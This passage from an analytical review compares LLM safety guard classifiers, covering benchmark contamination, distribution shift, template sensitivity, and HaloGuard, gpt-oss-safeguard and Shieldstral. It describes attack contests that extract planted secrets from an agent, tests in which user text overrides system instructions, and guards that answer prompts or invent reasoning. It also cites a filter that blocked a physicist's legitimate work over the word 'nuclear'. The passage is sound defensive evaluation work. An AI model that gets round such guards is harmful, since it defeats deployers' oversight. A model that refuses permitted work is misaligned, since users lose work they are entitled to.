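In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured contamination directly, which requires access to the training data. They compared the benchmarks used to score their small Russian and English guard with all 736,803 texts in its training data. At least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with the training data, as did 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 benchmark and 10.0% of the S-Eval attack set.

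They then removed the overlapping items and scored the guard again. The largest change was on S-Eval, where all the overlap was in one family of attacks. Removing that whole family lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784. On Aegis 2.0, removing 199 exact copies left F1 at 0.823, and the strictest cut lowered it to 0.809.

Contamination therefore inflated this guard's scores only slightly, though the finding has two limits. The comparison could not detect translated or disguised copies. For example, an English translation of the Russian injection test showed an overlap of only 0.07%. Training on a test item may also improve a guard's results on similar items that remain after the copies are removed. Oblakov and colleagues therefore do not treat their recall of 0.999 on the Russian test as independent evidence, although removing the copies hardly changed it.

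They also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and tested the finished guard on them once. Recall on the attacks was 91%, higher than on two of the three development sets. However, the guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe chatbot replies, a false-positive rate of 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on those two sets. The safe replies continued a role-play in character, and the guard judged each one without the prompt that led to it. The sample is small, so the false-positive rate is uncertain (45% to 67%), but the increase is far larger than any effect of removing contaminated items. The result also shows that a guard's false-positive rate can rise sharply on unfamiliar text even when recall holds up, which a test containing only attacks would have missed.

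*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the best evidence on distribution shift. Fomin collected 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Classifiers are usually tested on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on. Fomin compared this with a stricter test, which uses prompts from a dataset left out of training entirely.

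With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the usual test gave an AUC of 0.996 and the stricter one 0.912. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one.) Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. It also varied by dataset, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

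Fomin found that a classifier could identify the source dataset of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to label their prompts correctly. A classifier can learn, for instance, that anything formatted like an office email is safe. Seven standard remedies changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, which suggests the problem is hard to fix through training. Fomin's classifiers are much simpler than Qwen3Guard, so the effect may differ in size there. The results do show that a large drop can occur without the test prompts having been in the training data.

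Poor results on unfamiliar prompts can also be wrongly attributed to memorisation. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector from the company Protect AI on 50 items that a language model had generated and that partly overlapped with public data. The detector's F1 was 1.000. On 200 JailbreakBench prompts that the paper describes as unseen, its F1 was 0.000, and the paper took this as evidence of memorisation.

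But Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection that does not detect jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, and contain no injected instructions. Fomin tested the same detector on other datasets, and it caught 0% of plain harmful requests. The simplest explanation for the zero is that Neves and colleagues gave the detector a task it was not built for. A buyer who looked only at the 1.000 would still have been badly misled about what the detector covers.

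Neves and colleagues' own guard, GuardNet, also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. On the 50 generated items, its F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold and 0.92 at the best threshold. On the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, its best F1 was 0.714, with a false-positive rate of 53%. Flagging all 200 prompts would have given an F1 of 0.667.

None of these studies establishes why Qwen3Guard's recall fell so far. Distribution shift and harder prompts seem to me more likely than memorisation to be the main cause, but a proper test would need new prompts written in the old jailbreak style and old requests rewritten in professional settings. If a guard did well on the new prompts and badly on the rewritten requests, difficulty would be the better explanation.

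### Guards that answer, and the effect of the template

Two guards sometimes answered prompts as a chatbot would instead of classifying them. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to stop. Young identified these answers automatically by looking for long, conversational outputs, and checked only a sample by hand. A likely cause is that both guards are language models adapted from general assistants, and certain prompts bring back the earlier behaviour.

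Young regards this as worse than an ordinary miss because the guard creates new harmful text. In most products, though, the user never sees the guard's output. When the software finds no verdict, it does whatever its developer chose for that case. That choice would make a large difference for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young reports that it correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The remaining 37.6% presumably produced no readable verdict, which Young's accuracy figures appear to count as errors. If the software blocked every prompt without a readable verdict, the guardrail would stop about 87% of harmful prompts and about 34% of harmless ones.

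Oblakov and colleagues, who compared 35 guards, instead exclude any item without a usable verdict. In one case this removed 24.6% of a dataset. The same guard could therefore score poorly in Young's study and respectably in theirs.

Deployers can prevent much of this. IBM's model page, *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, shows the guard running with its built-in template, no random sampling and a limit of 20 tokens. Young used a low temperature, which adds a little randomness, and allowed 128 tokens, enough for a paragraph. A deployer can also skip the generated text and compare the probabilities of the two verdict words, provided that the software reads them at the position where the verdict appears. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that WildGuard's verdict is not the first token it generates, so a program that reads the first token gets a nearly meaningless score. The paper recommends recording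 the combined probability of the two verdict words and treating a total well below 1 as a format failure.

The wording around the prompt also affects accuracy. Young gave five guards the same 1,445 prompts in seven templates, six made for particular guards and one generic. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% with the generic template to 69.3% with one made for a different guard, and was 63.2% with its own. The model card *shieldgemma-2b* warns that the guard is highly sensitive to how the deployer describes the safety principles, and Google's *Model Page* says the full prompt must follow a specific pattern for best results.

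Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across the templates, but it had the largest fall in recall on new prompts. A guard's performance can evidently depend heavily on the style of the request even when it varies little between templates, although Young suggests that such stability may indicate a guard that generalises well.

General models acting as judges can be even more sensitive to wording. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded instructions for spotting injected commands. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset when given the wording with the highest recall. A benchmark score for a prompted judge therefore applies only to the exact instructions used.

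### What a private test set must contain

A deployer needs test prompts that no guard developer has trained on. It can write them or take them from its own traffic, with users' personal details removed, and must keep them unpublished. It should label them under its own policy, ideally with two people working separately, because public labels may follow another policy or be wrong.

The test set needs plenty of harmless prompts. If a guard allowed all ten of Young's harmless new prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The harmless prompts should also resemble the harmful ones in subject and tone. If all the professional-sounding prompts in a test were harmful, a guard that flagged anything professional-sounding would score very well. Oblakov and colleagues pair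 each harmful prompt in their Russian development sets with a harmless one from the same field, such as illegal drugs with pharmacology.

Several people should write the harmful prompts, including some who have not seen which prompts the guard misses. The set should include paraphrases, since *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a response without changing its meaning shifts guards' scores, especially those of smaller models. If the guard will check responses, the set also needs safe and harmful responses, including safe responses to harmful prompts.

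Every test item should reach the guard in the form it will have in production, with the same template and surrounding text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to the input can change a guard's verdict on a safe question. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote agents' tool calls as shell commands that perform the same actions, and the false-positive rates of three specialised guards rose by between 27 and 47 points. Those guards were run through adapters and had weak scores to begin with, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a deployer can easily test the format its own agent uses.

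The deployer should report recall and the false-positive rate separately, so that the mix of prompts can't distort the comparison as it did in Young's study. Unreadable verdicts should count as blocked or allowed requests, depending on how the live guardrail would handle them.

Finally, the deployer should split the set in two, using one part to choose the guard, template and threshold, and running the chosen combination on the other part only once. If it changes the guardrail because of the result, it needs fresh prompts for the next final test.

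## HaloGuard 1.0 and its uneven false alarms

HaloGuard 1.0, an open-weight guard from July 2026, is meant to classify requests by their purpose rather than by alarming words. Chen got good results on Chinese legal questions by pairing such words with innocent purposes in the training data. HaloGuard's developer, the US company Astroware, did the same across dozens of subjects and 46 languages. The guard comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, both built on the general language model Qwen3.5. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the model card for the smaller size, recommends it for checking every request with little delay. The larger one can recheck requests when the smaller one's result is uncertain.

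### A constitution that generates the training data

HaloGuard's developers wrote policies first and then had language models generate prompts to match, a method they adapted from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Guard developers usually collect prompts first and then sort them into categories. HaloGuard's 46 policies, which its developers call a constitution, are divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the policies cover kinds of harm, such as violence or fraud, and the other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and cooking.

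Each harmful subcategory has a short specification. The one on choosing flammable substances for arson includes a description and a list of words that both arsonists and innocent people use, such as "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also names the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with arson, including forensic work and lighting campfires, and lists the forms a request can take: direct or hypothetical, overview or step by step, prose or list. Combining these forms produces many different prompts from one subcategory.

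Language models write tidier prompts than people do, and a guard could learn to recognise that tidiness, so the developers gave the generator real prompts to imitate. The dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful policy, and 17% are ordinary requests.

The deployed guard's input contains a short definition of "safe" and "unsafe" and the names of the 29 harmful categories, but not the full constitution. The guard returns a verdict, a category and a probability. A deployer can ignore a category or move the threshold, but changing what the guard counts as fraud would probably take new training data.

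### A harmless twin for each harmful subcategory

In the arson example, the harmful prompt asks for help choosing an accelerant to burn down a building. Its twin might ask how a fire investigator uses a pour pattern to tell whether somebody used an accelerant. The generator writes both in one step and keeps the subject, tone and vocabulary as close as it can, so that only the intent differs. The violence policy also has a harmless section for idioms like "kill it in the market".

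An invented example shows why this should help. Suppose "accelerant" appears in 100 training prompts, 90 of them harmful. A guard that judged these prompts by that word alone would be right 90% of the time, so training would teach it little else. Adding a harmless twin for each of the 90 puts the word in 90 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and the best guess from the word alone is then right only 53% of the time. In Chen's formula, training would push the weight on that word towards zero.

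The developers wrote the harmless twins from nine angles, including law, history, journalism and forensic detection, so a guard might learn that a scholarly tone means a safe request. To prevent this, they instructed the generator to reject harmful requests disguised as history or fiction. They also applied the same wrappers, such as role-play or unusual encodings, to both harmful and harmless prompts. Young's study found that most harmful prompts set in a business context got past the guards, but it came out before HaloGuard and did not include it.

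Every subcategory has a counterpart, but many individual prompts probably do not. About 231,000 records in the pool of generated data belong to a pair, while the release has 1.26 million records.

The clearest evidence that both halves of a pair matter comes from the guard's successor, which checks responses. In an early experiment described in *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to classify whole topics as safe.

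### One threshold or many

A guard that returns a category can use a different threshold for each one. A deployer might block suspected chemical-weapons requests at a score of 0.3, because a miss could be catastrophic, but block drug requests only at 0.8, because nurses and students often ask about drugs. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes cannot set thresholds by category on their own.

Setting a separate threshold for each category takes a lot of labelled data. Showing that one category's false-positive rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 harmless prompts, so 29 categories need about 8,700. False alarms also add up, because a harmless request is blocked if any category crosses its threshold. If each of the 29 categories wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless requests, the total could reach 4.35%.

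Astroware's documents are inconsistent about whether HaloGuard uses a separate threshold for each label. In the published design, each label has its own threshold, calibrated on held-out data. But according to the smaller model's card, the release applies a single threshold of 0.65 to every category, and the reported results are for that setting. *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the card for the larger model, reports the same results for the smaller model at a threshold of 0.50. Deployers who want per-label thresholds will have to add them in their own code, using the category and probability that the guard returns. Whichever threshold they choose, they should measure the error rates themselves.

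### Results on seven English benchmarks

The smaller HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public prompt benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The best earlier guard in the comparison, PolyGuard, averaged 87.0 with nearly nine times as many parameters. The table gives results for three of the seven benchmarks and the overall average.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average F1 |
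|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 0.8B | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |

The large gaps between HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard on the first two benchmarks are mostly due to Qwen3Guard being scored in strict mode. In loose mode, its scores on these benchmarks are close to those of the smaller HaloGuard. HaloGuard still leads overall, because Qwen3Guard's average is about the same in either mode.

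A more serious problem is that the benchmarks used to test HaloGuard also influenced its training. The generator imitated prompts that included the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and the developers used benchmark results to adjust the mix of training data between rounds. They kept the test portions out of training, which guards against direct contamination, but Fomin's results suggest that HaloGuard would score lower on datasets it had not trained on.

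The 4.3% may also understate the false alarm rate. Two of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so no guard can raise a false alarm on them. If the 4.3% is a plain average that counts those two as zero, the average over the other five is 6.0%.

Astroware published two conflicting pairs of error rates for the larger model: a false-positive rate of 4.7% with a miss rate of 7.7%, and a false-positive rate of 3.5% with a miss rate of 9.6%. The model card notes the conflict in the false-positive rate and uses 4.7% because that figure comes from an itemised table. The choice of pair affects whether the larger model is worth its cost. Compared with the smaller model, it catches more harm with slightly more false alarms under the first pair, but under the second it raises fewer false alarms and catches no more harm. The two pairs appear to come from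 the same model at different thresholds, though Astroware does not confirm this.

### False alarms in other languages

In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. It had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, which is another form of the keyword problem. The developers then translated both the harmful prompts and their harmless twins into 46 languages, but this only partly fixed the problem.

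The results below are for PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of prompts in 17 languages.

| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
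| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The smaller HaloGuard model flags more than two thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic group. The published rates imply that about 43% of the benchmark's prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 60, compared with the model's 66.2. If 1% of live traffic were harmful, the model would wrongly flag about 67,800 of every 100,000 requests, and only 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

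PolyGuardPrompts includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the 68.5% and 62.7% reported for those groups almost certainly describe Hindi and Thai alone. Weighting each group in the table by its number of languages in the benchmark supports this, because it reproduces Astroware's overall false-positive rates of 23.9% and 19.2%. Thirty of the 46 translated languages, including Bengali, Vietnamese and all seven African ones, have no published result on this benchmark.

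The English false-positive rate also needs explaining, since it rises from 4.3% on the seven benchmarks to 22.1% on PolyGuardPrompts. Harder prompts are an unlikely cause, because PolyGuardPrompts draws on the same WildGuard data as WildGuardTest, where the smaller model's F1 of 95.9 allows a false-positive rate of at most about 7%. A lower threshold would explain both the rise in false alarms and the fall in missed harm from 9.5% to 0.3%, but the model cards do not give the threshold for the language results. If the threshold was lower, the two sets of results describe different operating points, and a deployer cannot get the 4.3% false-positive rate and the 0.3% miss rate together.

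A paragraph in the larger model's card, apparently left over from an earlier draft, reports the opposite pattern. False alarms are rare in every group, but the smaller model misses 52.3% of harmful Indic prompts and 66.7% of harmful Southeast Asian ones. These figures may come from an earlier version of the model. If they come from the same weights at a higher threshold, then raising the threshold only replaces a high false alarm rate with a high miss rate, and the guard does not separate harmful from harmless prompts well enough to be useful in these languages.

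The developers attribute the uneven false alarms to thin training data. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is even lower, at 25.4%, and their false-positive rate is a third of the Indic rate. I would also expect a shortage of harmful examples to cause misses, and the larger model's card gives the same explanation for misses. The quality of the translations and the base model's grasp of Hindi and Thai seem likelier causes to me, but nobody has published a test of either.

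### Relabelling the failures

Some of the errors counted against HaloGuard on the English benchmarks were errors in the benchmarks' labels. The developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's failures against their own constitution. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be benchmark mistakes, 648 to be real errors and 41 to be too ambiguous to settle. Two clear examples of benchmark mistakes are a request for a joke about men and one for a plan for world domination, both of which had been labelled harmful.

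The reviewers overturned 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. These shares imply that the 1,420 failures were about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. After these corrections, the smaller model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%, its false-positive rate falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, and its F1 rises from 90.9 to 95.3.

Astroware is wrong to call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound. The developers reviewed only failures, so every correction turned a failure into a success. They did not check prompts where the guard and the benchmark agreed, and some of those labels must also be wrong. About 716 of the misses turned out to be harmless prompts that the guard had rightly let through. If the guard let through four in five of the harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful in the benchmarks, it would have flagged about 180 others. Those would have counted as correct detections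 on the benchmarks, but they are false alarms under the constitution and would add more than a third to the 475 or so that the review confirmed.

A second difficulty is that using the developer's own constitution to settle disputed labels naturally favours a guard trained on it. The rival guards' results did not get the same review, so the corrected 95.3 cannot be fairly compared with PolyGuard's 87.0. For the later response guard, Lenin and colleagues separated wrong labels from differences of policy. Of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy differences, and counted 66.6% as real errors, with some errors falling into two categories. The 1.0 review had no category for policy differences, so some of the 731 labels it counted as mistakes may be reasonable under another policy.

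A fairer review would take a random sample of all the prompts, hide the guard's verdict from the reviewers, and apply the corrected labels to every guard in the comparison.

### Long inputs

HaloGuard was trained on prompts of up to 1,200 tokens, but users paste in whole documents. It divides a long input into overlapping windows, classifies each one, and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. Because the windows overlap, a short harmful passage cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next. Truncating the input would let an attacker put harmful text in the part that goes unchecked.

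The developers' example uses windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048. Four windows, starting at tokens 0, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144, cover an input of 10,000 tokens, so the guard has to run four times. Each run is another chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent and each window had the 4.3% false-positive rate, the rate for the whole document would be

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁴ = 16%.

Keeping the false alarm rate for the whole document at 4.3% would require a rate of about 1.1% per window. The classifier would then need a higher threshold and would miss more harmful content.

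The released software uses different settings. According to the smaller model's card, its default windows are 1,200 tokens long and advance by 256, so the same document takes 36 passes. If errors were independent, the false-positive rate would be 79%. But neighbouring windows share 944 of their 1,200 tokens, so their errors will tend to coincide and the real rate should be well below that. A deployer can measure it by running a few hundred long, harmless documents through the guard. The developers intend the windows mainly for checks that run in the background, where neither the delay nor a false alarm holds up a user.

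Windows do not help if the parts of a harmful request are further apart than one window's length. The software also classifies only the last user message in a conversation, so a deployer who wants earlier messages checked must first join them into one text.

### Weekly attacks and retraining

Astroware tries to keep up with new attacks by running a weekly contest. For four days, anyone can submit attacks on a test system in which HaloGuard screens requests to an AI agent. A language model scores the results. For attacks that try to extract secrets, the organisers plant known passwords and keys in the agent's environment and check for an exact match, because the agent might otherwise invent a convincing secret and fool the model. Novel and effective attacks earn more. The developers then spend three days retraining HaloGuard on the successful attacks, and the next round tests the new version.

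Even if this works as planned, an attack found on the first day keeps working for about a week, and longer against a deployer who has downloaded the weights and not replaced them. Each new version also needs retesting, because retraining can change verdicts on requests unrelated to the attacks. The contest accepts attacks only in English, including encoded English, so it is unlikely to improve the classifier much in Hindi or Thai.

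A hardening curve, which shows the share of attacks that succeed against each successive version, would be the natural evidence for such a scheme. Astroware released HaloGuard 1.0 without one and left it as future work.

Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* describes an earlier model, a retrained version of Qwen3Guard 4B and the first guard to use attacks from the contest. Its average F1 on the seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 86.5. On the OpenAI Moderation set, recall rose from 80.5% to 85.3%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 8.6% to 10.5%, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold. On Aegis, recall rose by 5.5 points with no extra false alarms, a real improvement. None of these figures measures whether the guard now stops the kinds of attack it was retrained on.

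One of HaloGuard's authors doubts that retraining directly on discovered attacks is a good long-term method. In a Manifund grant proposal, *contamination safe continual learning for ai guard models*, this author calls HaloGuard 1.0 a static release and warns that a guard may memorise an attack's wording without learning the weakness behind it. Repeated updates could also raise false positives, erase earlier protections and let test data leak into training. The proposed alternative is to have a reviewer describe the weakness that a group of attacks exploits, and to generate new harmful and harmless examples from that description alone. The targets, set in advance, are at least 30% fewer successful attacks than with the unchanged guard, at most one extra percentage point of false positives and at most two points of lost recall on older harms. The project had raised no money when the proposal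 was posted.

### Requests only

HaloGuard 1.0 checks only requests. It does not check the main model's responses or an agent's tool calls, or look for instructions hidden in documents the agent retrieves. By design, it gives a low score to insults that contain no harmful request, so a deployer who wants to moderate insults needs another guard.

HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, uses a separate 0.8-billion-parameter model for English responses, with the same constitution. Like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, it scores a response after every token. It stops the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets it catch a harmful answer only a word or two long.

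The first version of this guard had also learned a shortcut, which was to classify the prompt instead of the response. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so it could do well using the prompt alone. The team generated 106,043 new responses in matched pairs. About half of the unsafe ones begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged its weights with the original's.

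Average F1 on six response benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar responses, because the team used the guard's errors on those same benchmarks to decide what to generate. The false alarm rate again varies by benchmark. The final guard wrongly flags 27.0% of the safe responses in Aegis 2.0 but only 4.9% of those in WildGuardTest, where it misses 30.1% of the harmful ones.

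## gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which read the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral take the policy as part of their input, so a deployer can change what they count as fraud by editing the policy. HaloGuard's deployers can move its threshold, but changing its definition of fraud would probably take new training data. Llama Guard also reads its category descriptions from the input, but Meta trained it on one set of six categories, and rewriting them brought only small gains. OpenAI and Mistral trained their guards specifically to apply policies that other people write.

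The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives an example of why deployers want a guard that reads their own policy. A medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because its safety filter kept reacting to the word "nuclear", which comes up often in his work. A hospital running its own guard could write a policy that allows medical physics.

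### A written policy and a reasoned verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview, in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions retrained from its general open-weight models, gpt-oss. The deployer puts the policy in the system message, which holds a language model's standing instructions, and the text to be judged in the user message. The guard writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as a single digit or a record of the broken rule with a short justification. The deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

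A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI recommends using a model that reads the policy at run time for harms that are new or changing, and for deployers with too few labelled examples to train a classifier. A video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, for instance, is unlikely to have thousands of labelled posts.

OpenAI wrote its user guide with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools. The guide divides a policy into four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The game forum might define cheating as using software that gives a player an unfair advantage. Its policy could flag offers of such software, allow complaints about cheaters, and include an example of a joke that is only just permitted. Early testing suggested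 that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the guard can produce reasonable results with about 10,000.

### Safety Reasoner and the published results

The open models follow an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that model by reinforcement learning, giving it policies and texts to label and rewarding it when its label matched the judgment of human experts. The model tried out its own lines of reasoning, and training made it more likely to use whichever ones led to the experts' answers.

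OpenAI often launches a product with a strict policy in Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policy as evidence about the real risks comes in. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. Safety Reasoner checks images and the output of the video generator Sora 2 step by step during generation.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on three test sets. In the first, which is internal, each text comes with several policies at once, and the guard scores a point only if its verdicts are right under all of them. The other two are public sets of prompts, scored by F1.

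| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies. If each text had ten policies and the errors were independent, it would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each policy, though OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text. The comparison with plain gpt-oss is more informative because it isolates the effect of the extra training. That training added about 14 points for the larger model and 11 for the smaller. The smaller guard did nearly as well as the larger one on all three sets, so most deployers have little reason to pay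 for the larger.

None of the three sets is a good test of how the guard handles a policy written outside OpenAI. OpenAI labelled the moderation set and supplied its own internal policies for the test. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt adapted from some of those policies.

HaloGuard's results are consistent with OpenAI's warning that dedicated classifiers can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The smaller HaloGuard outscored the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard on both public sets, although HaloGuard's training data imitated some ToxicChat prompts. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out the texts that Safety Reasoner should examine. It also runs some checks in the background and lets the user see the answer before they finish.

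The technical report describes two further weaknesses. The guard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that does not match the policy it received, so an auditor who uses it to explain a disputed decision has to check it against the policy. The guard also reads untrusted text, and OpenAI tested whether a user message could override the system message. The 20B guard followed the system message in 51% of these tests, compared with 64% for the plain model. The tests used the guard as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, so they do not measure how often hostile text would change a verdict. But the policy is also placed in the system message, so a deployer should test whether hostile text can override it.

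### Shieldstral's yes-or-no question

Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, handles images as well as text, and answers with one word. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues describe it in *Shieldstral* (2026). Apart from a fixed system message, the input has three parts:

- The instruction describes the setting and how strict to be, and usually stays the same for a whole product.
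- The query is one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- The document is the prompt, response, conversation or image to be judged.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Shieldstral's software keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1 with the softmax function:

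s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logit for "yes" is 4 and the logit for "no" is 2, the score is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) = 54.6 / 62.0 = 0.88. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 10 and 8 would give the same result. At the default threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags the document whenever "yes" has the higher logit.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* includes scores from real runs. On a policy question about promoting violence, a request for core-strength exercises scored 0.003, and a question about hurting someone without getting caught scored 0.986. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, judged for a children's education site, scored 0.531, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.12 between the logits. A threshold of 0.5 flags this request, while a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

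Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes these scores as calibrated, but the technical report contains no comparison of scores with how often the guard is right.

### Pairs that break one policy and not its neighbour

A guard can do well on most benchmarks by recognising harmful text in general, without using the question. Mistral designed the training data to make that strategy fail. Of about 54.1 million training examples, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, which Mistral converted into the three-part format. For a text labelled violent, for example, Mistral paired the text with a question about violence, with the answer "yes", and with questions about harms it did not contain, with the answer "no".

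Public datasets seldom distinguish between closely related harms, so Mistral generated another 4.4 million examples. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it fell into one harm category but not a neighbouring one, and wrote a question about each category. The rewritten text appeared twice in the training data, with the answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a guard could get both right only by using the question.

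HaloGuard's pairs contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. In Shieldstral's pairs, the text is harmful in both cases, but only one case involves the harm the deployer asked about.

Calvi and colleagues measured what the generated examples added, using a validation set of neighbouring categories:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1 |
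| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4 |
| Final mixture of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7 |

The F1 in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because a guard that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of 76.7. The base model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for the other 62.2%. The precision and recall in the second row imply that this version wrongly flagged about half of the texts that broke only the neighbouring policy. Mistral then averaged the weights of the model trained on all the data, the model trained on public data, and a general assistant. This reduced the share of these texts wrongly flagged to about 12%, but also lowered recall by nine points.

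One step in Mistral's data preparation may make the guard less flexible. Mistral had a language model check the labels in the public datasets and removed every example where the model disagreed with the label. This removes mistakes, but it must also remove some texts on which two reasonable policies differ, and those texts are the most useful for teaching a guard that policies vary.

### A tie on text and a gap on unfamiliar policies

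Mistral compared the two guards on public text benchmarks, where both averaged an F1 of 84.9, and on a test of unfamiliar policies, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20B led by 94.1 to 91.3. A third guard that accepts written policies, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, scored 91.8 on the second test. Both gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron wrote out their reasoning there, while Shieldstral produced one token. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model card, shows how much the equal averages conceal:

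| Test set (F1) | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| PolyGuard, prompts in 17 languages | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 |

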